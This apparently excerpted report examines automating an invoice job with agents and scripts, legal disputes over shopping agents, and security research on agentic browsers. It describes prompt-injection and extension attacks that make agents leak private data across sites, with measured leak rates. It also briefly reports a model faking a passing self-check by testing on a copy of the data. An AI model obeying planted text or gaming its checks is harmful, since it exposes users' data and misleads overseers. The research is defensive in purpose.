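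Using an agent for the whole job makes more sense when there are many portals with little traffic. If 200 suppliers each had their own portal and sent one invoice a month, writing a script for each would take about 127 hours, even at the 38 minutes Průcha and colleagues' quickest script took. An agent would cost about $670 a year at $0.28 a run. But at the success rate they measured on invoices, 960 of the 2,400 runs would fail, and a clerk would have to find and repair them. The agent is worth using only if it fails far less often than that and a check other than its own report catches the failures.

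### Agents that leave a script behind

If a job repeats, a firm could pay once for an agent to write a script, then reuse the script. *Agentic Compilation* (2026) describes a system in which a model writes the workflow as a data file, and a fixed engine then runs the file without calling the model.

In *PreAct* (Li, 2026), a model turns the recording of an agent's first successful run at a task into a small program. Before each action, the program checks that the screen looks as expected, and if it doesn't, the agent takes over from there. In the invoice job, the program might confirm that the form was open before typing the total. Replays ran 8.5 to 13 times faster than the agent and needed no model for the individual steps.

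Some of these programs ran to the last step without doing the task. One filled in a new contact on a phone and pressed Save, but no contact appeared. Before storing each program, Li therefore resets the system, runs the program again and has a separate checker examine the result.

Li compared first and second runs on 15 phone tasks, 6 desktop tasks and 12 web tasks. With the test, the second run solved an average of 1.2 more phone tasks and 0.2 more desktop tasks than the first. Without it, the second run solved 1.4 fewer phone tasks and 2.4 fewer desktop tasks, because the faulty programs stayed in use.

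The web tasks asked for values from a shop's administration pages. When Li left out the test, no stored program solved any of them. With the test, the system rejected about 83% of the programs. Li then let the agent start over whenever no program was left. The second run solved 6.25 of the 12 tasks, close to the first run's 7.25, but saved no model costs because the agent was doing the work again.

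The test would be risky on a live accounting system because it repeats the task, so it would post the invoice twice. Li acknowledges that tasks such as payments need a different check, such as reading the final state or using a test copy. The test also took about 1.6 times as long as the original run on phones and 2.2 times as long on desktops, so a program has to run several times before it saves much time.

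García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, calculated when such an investment pays. If the recorded runs and the writing of the workflow cost $C$, an agent run costs $a$ and a workflow run costs $r$, the workflow has paid for itself after

$$\frac{C}{a-r}$$

runs. For a task that moved a phone alarm and switched off the others, $C$ was $0.063, $a$ was $0.001573 and $r$ was $0.000034, which gives 41 runs. Two other tasks needed 31 and 50. These agents used APIs rather than screens, and $C$ doesn't include anyone's time. If a developer who costs $50 an hour spends one hour reviewing the workflow, the break-even point rises to more than 32,000 runs.

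The workflows solved all 30 test cases, while the agent solved 29. A typical workflow run took 0.6 seconds, compared with 46 for the agent, and cost a ninety-eighth as much. Most workflow steps were ordinary code. For steps that needed judgement, a model chose from a fixed list, such as the musical genres in a database, and the workflow stopped with an error if the model's answer wasn't on the list. The same method would suit the choice between invoice, reminder and credit note.

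When made from one recorded run, the workflows for two of the three tasks solved only 4 and 2 of their 10 test cases, because they treated details of that run as fixed. When made from three, both solved all 10. A workflow made from one morning's invoices might similarly treat every total as euros. Three runs were enough here because they covered the ways the requests varied. A workflow could still have problems months later with something its recorded runs didn't include, such as a supplier's first credit note.

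García-Carrasco and colleagues also found that a model can pass its own check without testing the workflow on the real system. In an early experiment, the model built a copy of the data it had seen, ran the workflow on the copy and reported that the workflow worked. The researchers had to add a rule requiring the workflow to read from the real system.

Workflows that use screens also have the usual selector problems. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) describes saved procedures that refer to elements by temporary numbers, which may be out of date after the first click. Models also invent selectors for elements that don't exist, as *Practical Limits of Autonomous Test Repair* found in a business application.

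A correct procedure can still run in the wrong application. Li's system once chose a program written for the Chrome browser for a task in Thunderbird, an email client, because both descriptions contained the words "open" and "message". *SkillShift-Bench* (2026) adds that some failures come from the state of the system during the run, such as a server error, and that repairing the stored script cannot prevent them.

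### Fixed code for the critical steps

In the other common design, the agent runs the task and calls fixed code for the steps that must be exact. Schulz and colleagues' agent, for example, searched for the patient and opened each exam, then called a tool that checked the text for signs of a pre-operative letter and saved the PDF. The researchers instructed it never to extract a report itself, partly because doing so used many tokens.

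The agent still made 16 mistakes. Schulz and colleagues suggest that the unwanted downloads came from the model misreading documents, although the fixed tool was supposed to check the text. Whatever the cause, a tool can work only on the page the agent has opened. If the agent opens the wrong exam, the tool may still save a usable PDF of it, and if the agent skips an exam, the tool doesn't run for that exam.

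The same could happen with a "post invoice" script. The script could reject a duplicate or a total that doesn't add up, but it couldn't detect an invoice that the agent never passed to it. The wholesaler would need a second piece of fixed code that reads every invoice number in the portal's list and compares them with the day's entries in the accounting system. That code should get the list directly from the portal, because a list supplied by the agent could leave out the same invoice.

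## Websites that detect, block or forbid automated visitors

Code that reads the supplier's full invoice list works only if the portal allows it access. Many websites try to block automated visitors, and they often can't distinguish a customer's robot from a criminal's. Xu and colleagues could exclude such websites from their benchmark, but a firm still needs to use its supplier's portal.

### Why websites limit automated visits

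Websites block automated visitors partly because criminals use programs to try stolen passwords on thousands of accounts, or to test stolen card numbers with small purchases. Even harmless programs can raise a site's server costs, because one program can request more pages in a minute than a person does in a day. Sites also want to prevent scraping, the automated copying of their content, when competitors could use their prices or listings.

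Other sites lose income when a program visits in a person's place. An agent looking for the cheapest hinges may ignore every advertisement. The AI company Perplexity remarked in its legal dispute with Amazon that AI agents "don't have eyeballs". Amazon made about $68.6 billion from advertising in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*.

The wholesaler's robot signs in once a day and downloads ten documents meant for the wholesaler. But the portal can't detect the robot's purpose, so it has to rely on signs that harmless and harmful programs share. Suppose a site has 100,000 visits a day, of which 2,000 are abusive, and a check stops 95% of the abusive visits and 1% of the others. The check stops 1,900 abusive visits and 980 legitimate ones, so about a third of the visits it stops are legitimate. Customers' robots probably make up a much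 larger share of those 980 than of all legitimate visits, because the check looks for signs of automation.

### What happens to a legitimate robot

| Measure | What the website does | Possible effect on the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps the requests from one account or network address in a given time | The portal refuses the last two downloads |
| CAPTCHA | Sets a test meant to be easy for people and hard for programs | The run waits at the test until it times out |
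| Behaviour check | Judges the visitor by signs such as the pace of its clicks | The portal blocks the robot or sends it a different page |
| Extra login step | Asks for more proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone | Nobody is there to read the code at six in the morning |
| Terms of use | Forbid automated visits or set conditions for them | The supplier closes the wholesaler's account |

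When a run stalls, the failure is easy to notice and a clerk can take over. A locked account causes more trouble because the clerk may use the same account and be locked out too. Agents that repeat failed actions, as many did in Bai and colleagues' tests, may make a lockout more likely, since repeated attempts can look like an attack.

A site may send a suspected robot a simplified page, an old copy or an empty list, which is harder to detect than a block. If the invoice list is empty, the robot may record that no invoices arrived, and nobody will notice the error until the supplier sends a reminder. The wholesaler could have the robot alert a clerk whenever the list stays empty for longer than usual.

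A robot or agent that encounters one of these checks should stop and hand over to a person. The firm can then ask the site's owner for permission or for another way to get the data. A supplier, for example, has good reason to help customers pay their bills.

Some sites also use a file called robots.txt to request that certain programs stay off certain pages, but the file cannot enforce this. Amazon says its own listed crawlers, programs that collect pages in bulk, obey such files. Amazon's shop has a robots.txt file too, and Modern Retail (2025) reported that the company had added a rule against ChatGPT-User, the program ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Amazon had already blocked GPTBot, which collects pages for training OpenAI's models.

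### The user's permission and the site owner's

The wholesaler can allow a robot to use its account, but the supplier owns the portal and may forbid robots. US courts have had to decide how much the user's permission matters when the site's owner objects.

The main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an anti-hacking law from the 1980s. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and thereby obtaining information. A company can sue under it if the violation costs at least $5,000 in a year. Judge Milan Smith discussed the earlier cases in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), his ruling for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

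*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016) comes closest to a conflict between users' permission and a website's refusal. Power ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. With its users' consent, it sent invitations to their friends through Facebook. Facebook told Power to stop, but Power continued, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable. Power could reasonably have thought at first that its users' consent was enough, but it couldn't rely on that consent after Facebook told it to stop.

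In *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), a district court decided that a browser extension did not access Facebook's computers when it copied data that Facebook had already sent to users' computers during their normal visits. The decision fits the Supreme Court's view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that access means entering a computer system or a part of it.

In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit warned against reading the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so broadly that everyday computer use becomes a crime. Ten years later, in *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the court said the law was meant to stop people from breaking into other people's computers.

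### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

Perplexity's browser, Comet, runs on the user's computer. When a user asks its agent, the Assistant, to find something on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which reply with instructions on where to go next.

Before Perplexity released its Comet browser, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Moez Kaba (2025) accused Perplexity of disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser. He wrote that Amazon put up a block in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how Comet's assistant identified itself in response to the block. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar California law.

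Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers direct the Assistant, so Perplexity is responsible for what the Assistant does in customers' accounts. It relied on *Power Ventures* because, like Facebook in that case, it had told the company to stop. Perplexity replied that only its users accessed Amazon's servers. It compared the Assistant to Apple's Safari browser, which can fill in an address at checkout without Apple visiting the shop's website.

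The district court sided with Amazon in March 2026. Judge Maxine Chesney found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the users' permission but without Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), she barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data the agents had collected. The Ninth Circuit put her order on hold during the appeal, then overturned it on 4 August.

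Smith's reasoning depends on Comet's design, in which only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon's servers. He took this point from EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital-rights group filed with Mozilla and others. The law punishes "whoever" gains access, meaning a person or company, and the Assistant is only a tool. Smith therefore concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the tool's help. He added that courts should read an unclear criminal law narrowly, and that Amazon's reading might expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

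The appeals court never decided whether a user's permission outweighs a site's refusal, because Perplexity didn't need authorisation if it didn't access Amazon's computers. *Power Ventures* still stands, and a company whose own machines access a site after its owner has refused can't safely rely on users' consent. The reasoning that helped Comet may therefore not protect agents that run in the cloud. Meta's assistant, Muse, runs on a machine in Meta's cloud, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

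Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case went back to the district court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The accusation could matter because Smith limited his ruling to the evidence he had and left open whether Perplexity might control the Assistant in a way that amounts to entering Amazon's servers.

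Smith also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of use. SiliconANGLE's *Amazon blocks Perplexity from sending its AI agents to purchase goods* (2025) reports that those terms ban robots and similar tools for gathering data. They also require agents to identify themselves. A contract claim can succeed even when an anti-hacking claim fails. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ over its scraping of public LinkedIn profiles, but a district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The wholesaler is more likely to lose its account under the portal's terms than to face an anti-hacking suit.

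### Who should decide whether an agent may enter

The argument for open access is based on the user's existing rights. If customers may sign in and buy hinges, it shouldn't matter much whether they use software to do it. A site that can reject any agent can also favour its own. Amazon has a shopping agent, Buy for Me, and Perplexity accuses Amazon of blocking rivals to protect its advertising. Smith also thought a ban would reduce consumers' choice.

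The argument for letting sites control agents starts with agents' mistakes. If an agent orders the wrong hinges, the shop has to handle the return. Kaba complains that Comet may miss the best price or delivery method and doesn't offer to add a product to an existing delivery. He also cites security reports that prompt injection and phishing can make Comet act against its user's interests. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing, quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026), that website owners are best placed to guard against such dangers.

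Amazon's evidence of harm was weak. Smith called the threat to its customer relations abstract. Only one of the security risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping website, and that website wasn't Amazon's. Better evidence might change this assessment, especially as agents make larger purchases.

Amazon's demand that agents identify themselves is easier to defend than a general ban. A shop that knows which agent placed an order can trace a fault or block one agent that causes problems without blocking the rest. Lara Hendrickson, an Amazon spokesperson, compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which she said should be open about what they do and respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. But identification also makes an agent easier to block, so a company that expects a ban has little reason to make its agent identify itself. Amazon has blocked dozens of outside agents,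 and it blocked Muse in September 2026 after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the product.

### Signed requests

A browser normally identifies itself with a user-agent string, a short text sent with each request. The site has no way to verify this text, so a fraudster's program can claim to be a respectable company's agent. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that adds a digital signature:

1. The agent's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
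2. The agent's software uses the private key to sign parts of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and the time at which the signature expires.
3. The site uses the public key to check the signature. Nobody can produce a valid one without the private key, and the expiry time limits the reuse of a copied signature.
4. The site then decides whether to admit, limit or block the agent.

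The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, set up a working group on the proposal in 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests the same year. Cloudflare, which protects websites, checks such signatures, as does the firewall sold by Amazon's cloud division. Amazon's own shop might still turn away agents that the firewall can recognise.

A signature identifies the agent's operator, but not which customer the agent is working for or whether that customer approved the purchase. It also doesn't guarantee that the agent will act correctly. Signing works better for agents in the cloud than for browsers on people's own computers, because an operator can't keep a private key secret if every copy of its browser contains it.

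Anyone can create keys, so each site still needs a list of operators it trusts. If most sites leave that list to a few large security companies, those companies will have a lot of influence over which agents can use the web. The wholesaler's own robot could sign its requests too, but the portal would have to know the wholesaler's key and choose to accept it.

### Interfaces that sites offer to agents

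A site can also give agents a separate interface. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets an agent place an order with a shop's own systems. Etsy sellers were the first to use it. Google followed in January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol, whose partners include Shopify, Walmart and Target.

WebMCP, a proposal from engineers at Google and Microsoft, would let a web page offer functions directly to an agent in the browser. The supplier's portal could offer a "list invoices" function that takes two dates, so the agent would no longer have to operate the date filter. The agent could work within the customer's existing login, and the supplier would know that an agent was calling the function.

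The site still chooses what to offer agents. A shop might let them buy but not cancel, or leave out details that agents need to compare prices. The prepared tools in Bechard and colleagues' tests had similar gaps. Shops and agent companies also have to agree on who pays when an agent orders the wrong product.

Large shops can expect extra sales from an agent interface. The wholesaler's supplier would gain little from one, since its customers already have to use the portal to get their invoices. The supplier will probably offer one only if the maker of its portal software includes it.

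## Logins, sessions and the separation between websites

The wholesaler's program has to sign in to the portal as a customer unless the supplier builds an interface for agents. A scripted robot usually has its own account and a stored password. An agentic browser often needs neither, because it works inside sessions its user has already opened.

| | Robot with its own account | Agent in a user's session |
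|---|---|---|
| Rights on a site | Those the firm gave the robot | Everything the user can do there |
| Sites within reach | Those for which it has a password | Every site where the user is logged in, unless the product limits this |
| How access ends | Someone disables the account or changes the password | The user logs out or the session expires |
| Name in the site's log | The robot's | The user's |

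### Accounts for scripted robots

A separate account allows least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task needs. The invoice robot needs to download invoices from the portal and create entries in the accounting system, but it doesn't need to change a supplier's bank details or release payments. Robots can still end up with more rights than they need. A developer in a hurry may give the robot all of a clerk's rights, including some the clerk no longer uses. And when a run stops because the robot lacks a right, the quickest fix is to grant a broad one. Nobody notices the extra rights because the script never uses them, but anyone who obtains the robot's password can.

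It is harder for a firm to store a robot's password safely than for a website to store a customer's. The website only has to check what the customer types, so it can keep a one-way hash instead of the password. The robot has to type the real password, so the firm must store it in a form that software can decode. Encryption protects the password if someone steals a copy of the database, but not if an attacker controls the server that decrypts it. Writing the password into the script is worse, because anyone who can read the script can read the password.

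A central server such as UiPath's Orchestrator, which stores credentials and starts jobs, therefore needs more protection than any single robot. A fault in the invoice script affects one job, but an outsider who exploited a flaw to control the server could get the passwords of dozens of robots or replace a process on every machine that runs it. The firm should install the server's security updates quickly and allow few people to change what it runs.

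Shared passwords cause trouble too. The supplier's portal may allow only one login per customer, so the clerk and the robot have to share it. When the clerk leaves the company, the wholesaler should change the password, but may be tempted not to because the robot will then fail until someone updates its stored copy.

Sharing an account also makes the portal's log less useful. Suppose someone downloads five years of invoices one night. The log records only the account, so the clerk, the robot, a developer testing the script or a thief could have done it. Even if the robot has its own account, the log doesn't show who started the job or which version of the script ran. To find out, the wholesaler would have to match the times in the portal's log with those in the central server's log, which works only if no two robots share the account.

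Unlike an agent, a script isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. If an invoice contains an instruction to change the supplier's bank details, the script has no step for doing so.

### Working inside a user's session

A firm that uses an agentic browser doesn't have to store another password, but the agent's access depends on where the user is logged in rather than on what the task requires. A clerk who wants help with one invoice may also be logged in to email, payroll and the company's bank.

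Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, found that all seven agentic browsers they tested could show the agent pages as the logged-in user sees them. ChatGPT Atlas's Agent Mode, which lets the agent act on pages, did this only after the user chose a logged-in setting, which then stayed on. Agent Mode and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome extension could also read a password that the page displayed as dots.

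An agent in a clerk's session also acts under the clerk's name, so the accounting system can't distinguish the agent's changes from the clerk's. UiPath's advice that an attended robot must not approve expense reports seems just as sensible for the agent.

Some products restrict which sites the agent can reach. For example, Anthropic blocks its agent from some sensitive sites, such as banks. A firm can also give the agent a separate browser profile with only the logins its task needs.

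### How a browser keeps websites apart

The same-origin policy is the browser rule that stops one website from reading or controlling another. The University of Washington dates it to 1995. Suppose the clerk has the bank's website open in one tab and a hostile page in another. The hostile page can run code, but the browser stops that code from reading the balance or pressing buttons in the bank's tab. The same applies if the hostile page displays the bank's page in a frame.

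Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, define the origin of a page $w$ as

$$o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w), \text{host}(w), \text{port}(w)).$$

The scheme is usually http or its encrypted version, https. The host is the name of the site, and the port is a number that identifies a service on the server. Code on one page may read data from another only if all three match. Two pages in different folders of the same site have the same origin. The http and https versions of a page have different origins, as do versions with and without "www".

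The policy limits what code can do but lets people move data between sites. If the clerk copies an account number from the bank's site and pastes it into another, the browser treats the transfer as intentional.

It is also harder to control what a page sends to another site than what it reads from that site. A hostile page can sometimes make the browser send a request to the bank, and the browser may attach the cookie that proves the clerk is logged in. Security researchers call this cross-site request forgery. Banks commonly defend against it by putting a secret value in each genuine form and rejecting requests without it. The hostile page can't read the bank's form, so it can't include the value in its request.

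An agent can get around both protections. It sends the text of the bank's page and the hostile page to the same model. If the model then types the balance into a form on the hostile page, the browser treats this much like typing by the clerk. No code from the hostile page has read the bank's page, so the browser has nothing to block. The agent can also fill in the bank's genuine form, which already contains the secret value. The clerk's protection now depends on the model not treating the hostile page's text as an instruction.

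### Seven agentic browsers compared

In late January and early February 2026, Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested what agents could read and do. They built simple pages about the animals a person called Alice liked, with cats on the main page, horses in a frame inside it and koalas on a page in another tab. They asked each agent which animals Alice liked. An answer that included horses showed that the agent had read the frame. They used other pages to test whether the agent could see hidden text, read what the user had typed and fill in a form.

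The table shows the results that matter most for moving data between websites. Atlas appears twice because its two modes behaved differently.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Reads a tab from another site | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
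| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

The top four could both read across sites and act on pages, which is what an attacker needs. Most of the stricter products were safer because they did less. Firefox sent its agent only the text of the main page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it. An agent limited in this way can't leak a bank balance through a form, but it also can't do useful work such as entering an invoice. Edge's agent was strict about frames but could read every open tab without asking, so it was safe only because it couldn't act on pages.

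The "no" entries are less certain than the "yes" entries because one success was enough for a "yes", while a "no" meant that the agent had failed in repeated attempts. The browser may withhold the frame from the model, in which case no rewording of the request will help. Alternatively, the model may receive the frame but refuse to report it, and a different request might then work. The tests didn't always show which was the cause. In early trials, Atlas's ordinary mode sometimes included text from frames, so its later refusals may have come from the model.

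### What the attacks need

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out one complete data theft, against Atlas in Agent Mode. Atlas summarised a page, included private text from another site's frame, and entered the summary into a form that sent it to the attacker's server. The theft also worked in the other direction, with the frame taking text from the page around it. It needed four conditions:

- The user has to ask the agent to work on a page with hostile content.
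- The agent has to be able to read both the hostile site and the private one.
- The agent has to obey the hostile text.
- The agent has to be able to send data to a place the attacker controls.

A fifth condition applies when the hostile page is the outer one. The private site must allow other sites to display it in a frame, and the browser must treat the user as logged in there. Many sites with private data prevent one or both. The reverse case is therefore more worrying. A hostile advertisement in a frame could take text from the email page around it.

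Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet met every condition except obeying the hostile text. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner asked each agent to follow the instructions on a test page, only Atlas did. They weren't trying to write sophisticated injections, so the refusals show only that these agents resisted a simple attempt. The Atlas attack also used a simplified injection, so it shows that data can cross between sites once the agent obeys, but it is weaker evidence of how hard it is to make the agent obey.

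Later demonstrations make those refusals less reassuring. According to Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet*, the security firm Zenity Labs used emails, calendar invitations and links at the 2026 Black Hat conference to make all three agents, as well as Atlas and Copilot in Edge, act against their users.

A hostile site may also get the agent to act on another site, for instance by submitting a form there. All four of the more capable products could in principle be made to do this. Claude for Chrome carried an additional risk because it could run its own JavaScript in any page or frame. In one demonstration, text in a frame led Claude to alter the surrounding page, though only after the user had confirmed the action.

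The second attack uses the agent's memory and doesn't require the agent to follow an attacker's instructions. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list Alice's animals from pages it had seen much earlier, but it did not keep the sites apart. If the clerk once visited a fake bank page with a false telephone number and asks for the bank's number weeks later, the agent may give the false one because it has lost the link between the number and its source. The researchers saw Comet mix sources in this way but did not carry out a full attack.

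### How the vendors responded

Roesner and Kohlbrenner told all seven vendors about their findings more than 60 days before publication. They report thoughtful replies from Brave, Google and Microsoft. OpenAI declined the report because it didn't include a complete prompt injection attack. Anthropic, Firefox and Perplexity had not replied when they wrote the paper.

The University of Washington later reported that Perplexity had also declined. The web summary by Roesner and Kohlbrenner lists Firefox as both declining and not replying, but the "declining" entry was probably meant to be Perplexity.

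OpenAI's objection is partly right, because a simplified injection doesn't show that Atlas's defences would fail in normal use. But OpenAI treats the injection as the only fault. A browser that relies on the model to separate websites has lost a protection that worked regardless of a page's content, and the vendor can restore some of that protection without waiting for someone to demonstrate a stronger attack.

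Gifts from Microsoft partly funded the study, in which Edge was among the safer products. The test pages and prompts are public, so others can check this result. The paper recommends that people avoid agentic browsers for now, while the web summary only advises caution, particularly with Claude for Chrome.

### How often data crosses between sites

Wang and colleagues built SOPBench to measure how often agents carry private data from one website to another. In each main test, the agent first helped a user on a page with private data, such as a bank account, an email inbox or a pharmacy order. It then moved to a page on another site, where the user gave it an ordinary task and an attacker had planted a request for the data from the first page.

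The tests combined ten kinds of private page with five kinds of receiving page. Nearly all were imitations made with GPT-5.4, so no real data was at risk. A run counted as a violation only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted into the second page. Wang and colleagues ran the open-source browsers 100 times on each of the 50 combinations, but Atlas and Comet only three times each because a person had to operate them. Added up from the published results, the violations for three of these set-ups were:

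| Page that received the data | Atlas, GPT-5.5 | Comet, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Comet, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 19 of 30 | 17 of 30 | 11 of 30 |
| Discord | 19 of 30 | 14 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| GitHub | 12 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Reddit | 20 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Google Forms | 29 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| All | 99 of 150 | 92 of 150 | 100 of 150 |

Google Forms was the worst case for all three. A likely reason is that forms are meant to ask for information, so a request for an account number looks less out of place there than in a Reddit comment. The attacker could also write the whole form but only part of a discussion page.

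BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, running GPT-5.4, leaked data to the imitation Reddit pages in about 20% of runs when people had written the planted text. The rate rose to just over half when another model had repeatedly revised the text to make it more effective. A defence that stops a simple attempt may therefore fail against an attacker who keeps refining the text.

These rates don't predict how often an ordinary user will lose data, because in every run the agent went straight from a private page to a hostile one. The models tested are also older than the best ones of late 2026. But even a much lower rate would be serious for a firm whose agent reads pages written by outsiders all day.

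Wang and colleagues also tested for leaks without an attacker. They put a private page in a frame on another site and asked BrowserOS to write a summary of the whole page, including the frame, in a text box on that site. It copied the private data in every run. The result is less serious than it appears, because the user had asked for everything on the page to be summarised and few private sites allow such framing. The researchers saw no leaks when the agent visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text.

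### Labelling data by its origin

Wang and colleagues' proposed defence, SOPGuard, makes the browser keep track of where the agent's data came from:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard labels the data with the page's origin.
2. When the model writes something based on that data, the new text inherits the label.
3. Before the agent writes into a page, SOPGuard compares the label with that page's origin.
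4. If they differ, it stops the action and asks the user.

In BrowserOS, this reduced the violation rate on SOPBench to zero and added between 2% and 6% to the running time. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before.

SOPGuard's result of zero depends on the user refusing the transfers it flags. Roesner and Kohlbrenner point to earlier research showing that people often miss warnings, and that frequent requests for permission make them less careful. The invoice job would produce many requests because it moves data from the supplier's website to the accounting system. With ten invoices a day, the clerk would soon approve the requests without looking, and no clerk would be there to answer those made at six in the morning.

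A firm could instead approve one route in advance, letting invoice numbers, dates and totals go from the portal only to the accounting system. Google has described a related idea for Chrome, which is to limit the agent to sites relevant to its task. Roesner and Kohlbrenner note that it is unclear how Chrome decides what is relevant and whether hostile text could influence that decision. A fixed list written by the firm would avoid this problem for a job as regular as the invoices.

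### Four zones and the paths between them

The security company Trail of Bits looks at the problem more broadly in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It divides an agentic browser's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working notes;
- third-party servers, which usually run the model;
- browsing origins, meaning the websites with the user's private data;
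- the external network, which includes hostile pages and documents.

Trouble starts when data moves between zones without a proper check. Trail of Bits distinguishes four such movements.

| Movement | What happens | In the invoice job |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Outside text enters the chat | The agent reads a PDF with a planted instruction |
| Context in | Private data from a website enters the chat | The agent reads a bank balance |
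| Reverse context in | The chat changes the user's state on a website | The agent logs the clerk in to a different account |
| Context out | Data from the chat leaves in a request | The agent opens a page whose address contains the balance |

A single movement can do limited harm, and combinations do more. Injection alone made agents repeat false information. Combining injection with "context out" leaked the conversation, and adding "context in" leaked private data from websites where the user was logged in. This last attack worked because the browsers automatically sent the user's cookies with the agent's requests.

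The table also shows a gap in SOPBench, which counts data as leaked only when the agent writes it into a page. Trail of Bits extracted data through the URLs of pages that the agent opened, so a defence has to monitor every kind of request.

In another test, the agent silently logged the user in to the attacker's account. A clerk who didn't notice might upload the firm's invoices there, and the attacker would then have them without taking anything from the clerk's real account.

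Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy with a list of every site and file whose content has entered the chat. While the list is empty, the agent may send requests to any site. Once it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin, and with two or more it may send none. This rule is simpler than SOPGuard and doesn't depend on the user staying alert. But it would stop an agent from completing the invoice job, since the agent would have read the portal before it opened the accounting system.

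The agent could still do the portal half of the job and pass each invoice to the "post invoice" script. Planted text might then cause a wrong total, but it could not make the agent read the company's accounts or send them anywhere, because the agent would have no access to them.

Separating websites doesn't help when the hostile text and the private data are on the same site. Trail of Bits sent a malicious direct message on Instagram, and an agent that summarised the user's messages leaked contact names and parts of other messages. One channel for the leak was Instagram's own chat, which an origin-based rule would allow. A supplier's portal that lets outsiders post messages could have the same weakness.

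Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because the vendors declined to coordinate disclosure, so buyers can't use the findings to choose between them. It also warns that many agentic browsers are weeks or months behind on security updates for Chromium, the open-source code they are built on. That delay could let an attacker combine a prompt injection with an ordinary browser flaw.

### Extensions that direct the built-in agent

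Browser extensions, like hostile websites, can reach the agent. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) reports research by the firm Forever Security, which found that an extension a user had installed could reach the AI built into Chrome, Comet, Edge and Opera Neon, as well as Claude's extension for Chrome. The firm calls its finding BragJack.

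All five products have one part in the browser that can read pages and take actions, and another on the vendor's servers that chooses the actions. The browser part accepts commands from one trusted web page belonging to the vendor. Extensions can often change web pages, and Forever Security's extension altered the trusted page so that its own commands appeared to come from the vendor. The extension needed only two common permissions, one of which ad blockers also use. The attack did not depend on the model misreading anything, so training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped.

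The effects depended on what each vendor allowed its AI to do. The extension could direct the agent in every product except Chrome, where it could read local files and switch on the camera and microphone. Comet was the worst case because the extension could direct the agent, read local files and obtain the browsing history.

Google fixed the Chrome flaw in early January 2026, in version 143.0.7499.192. The public catalogue of software flaws lists it as CVE-2026-0628, with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw, listed as CVE-2026-55945 with a severity of 4.2, on 2 July, in version 150.0.4078.48. The catalogue has no entries for the Comet, Opera Neon and Claude findings, which rest on Forever Security's account. The firm reports receiving rewards for all five findings, which suggests that the vendors accepted them.

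Edge's agent couldn't type into pages when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it, but a few months later Forever Security could make an agent in Edge act. Edge had probably gained new abilities in between. A firm that chose Edge because of its agent's limits would need to check those limits again after each major update.

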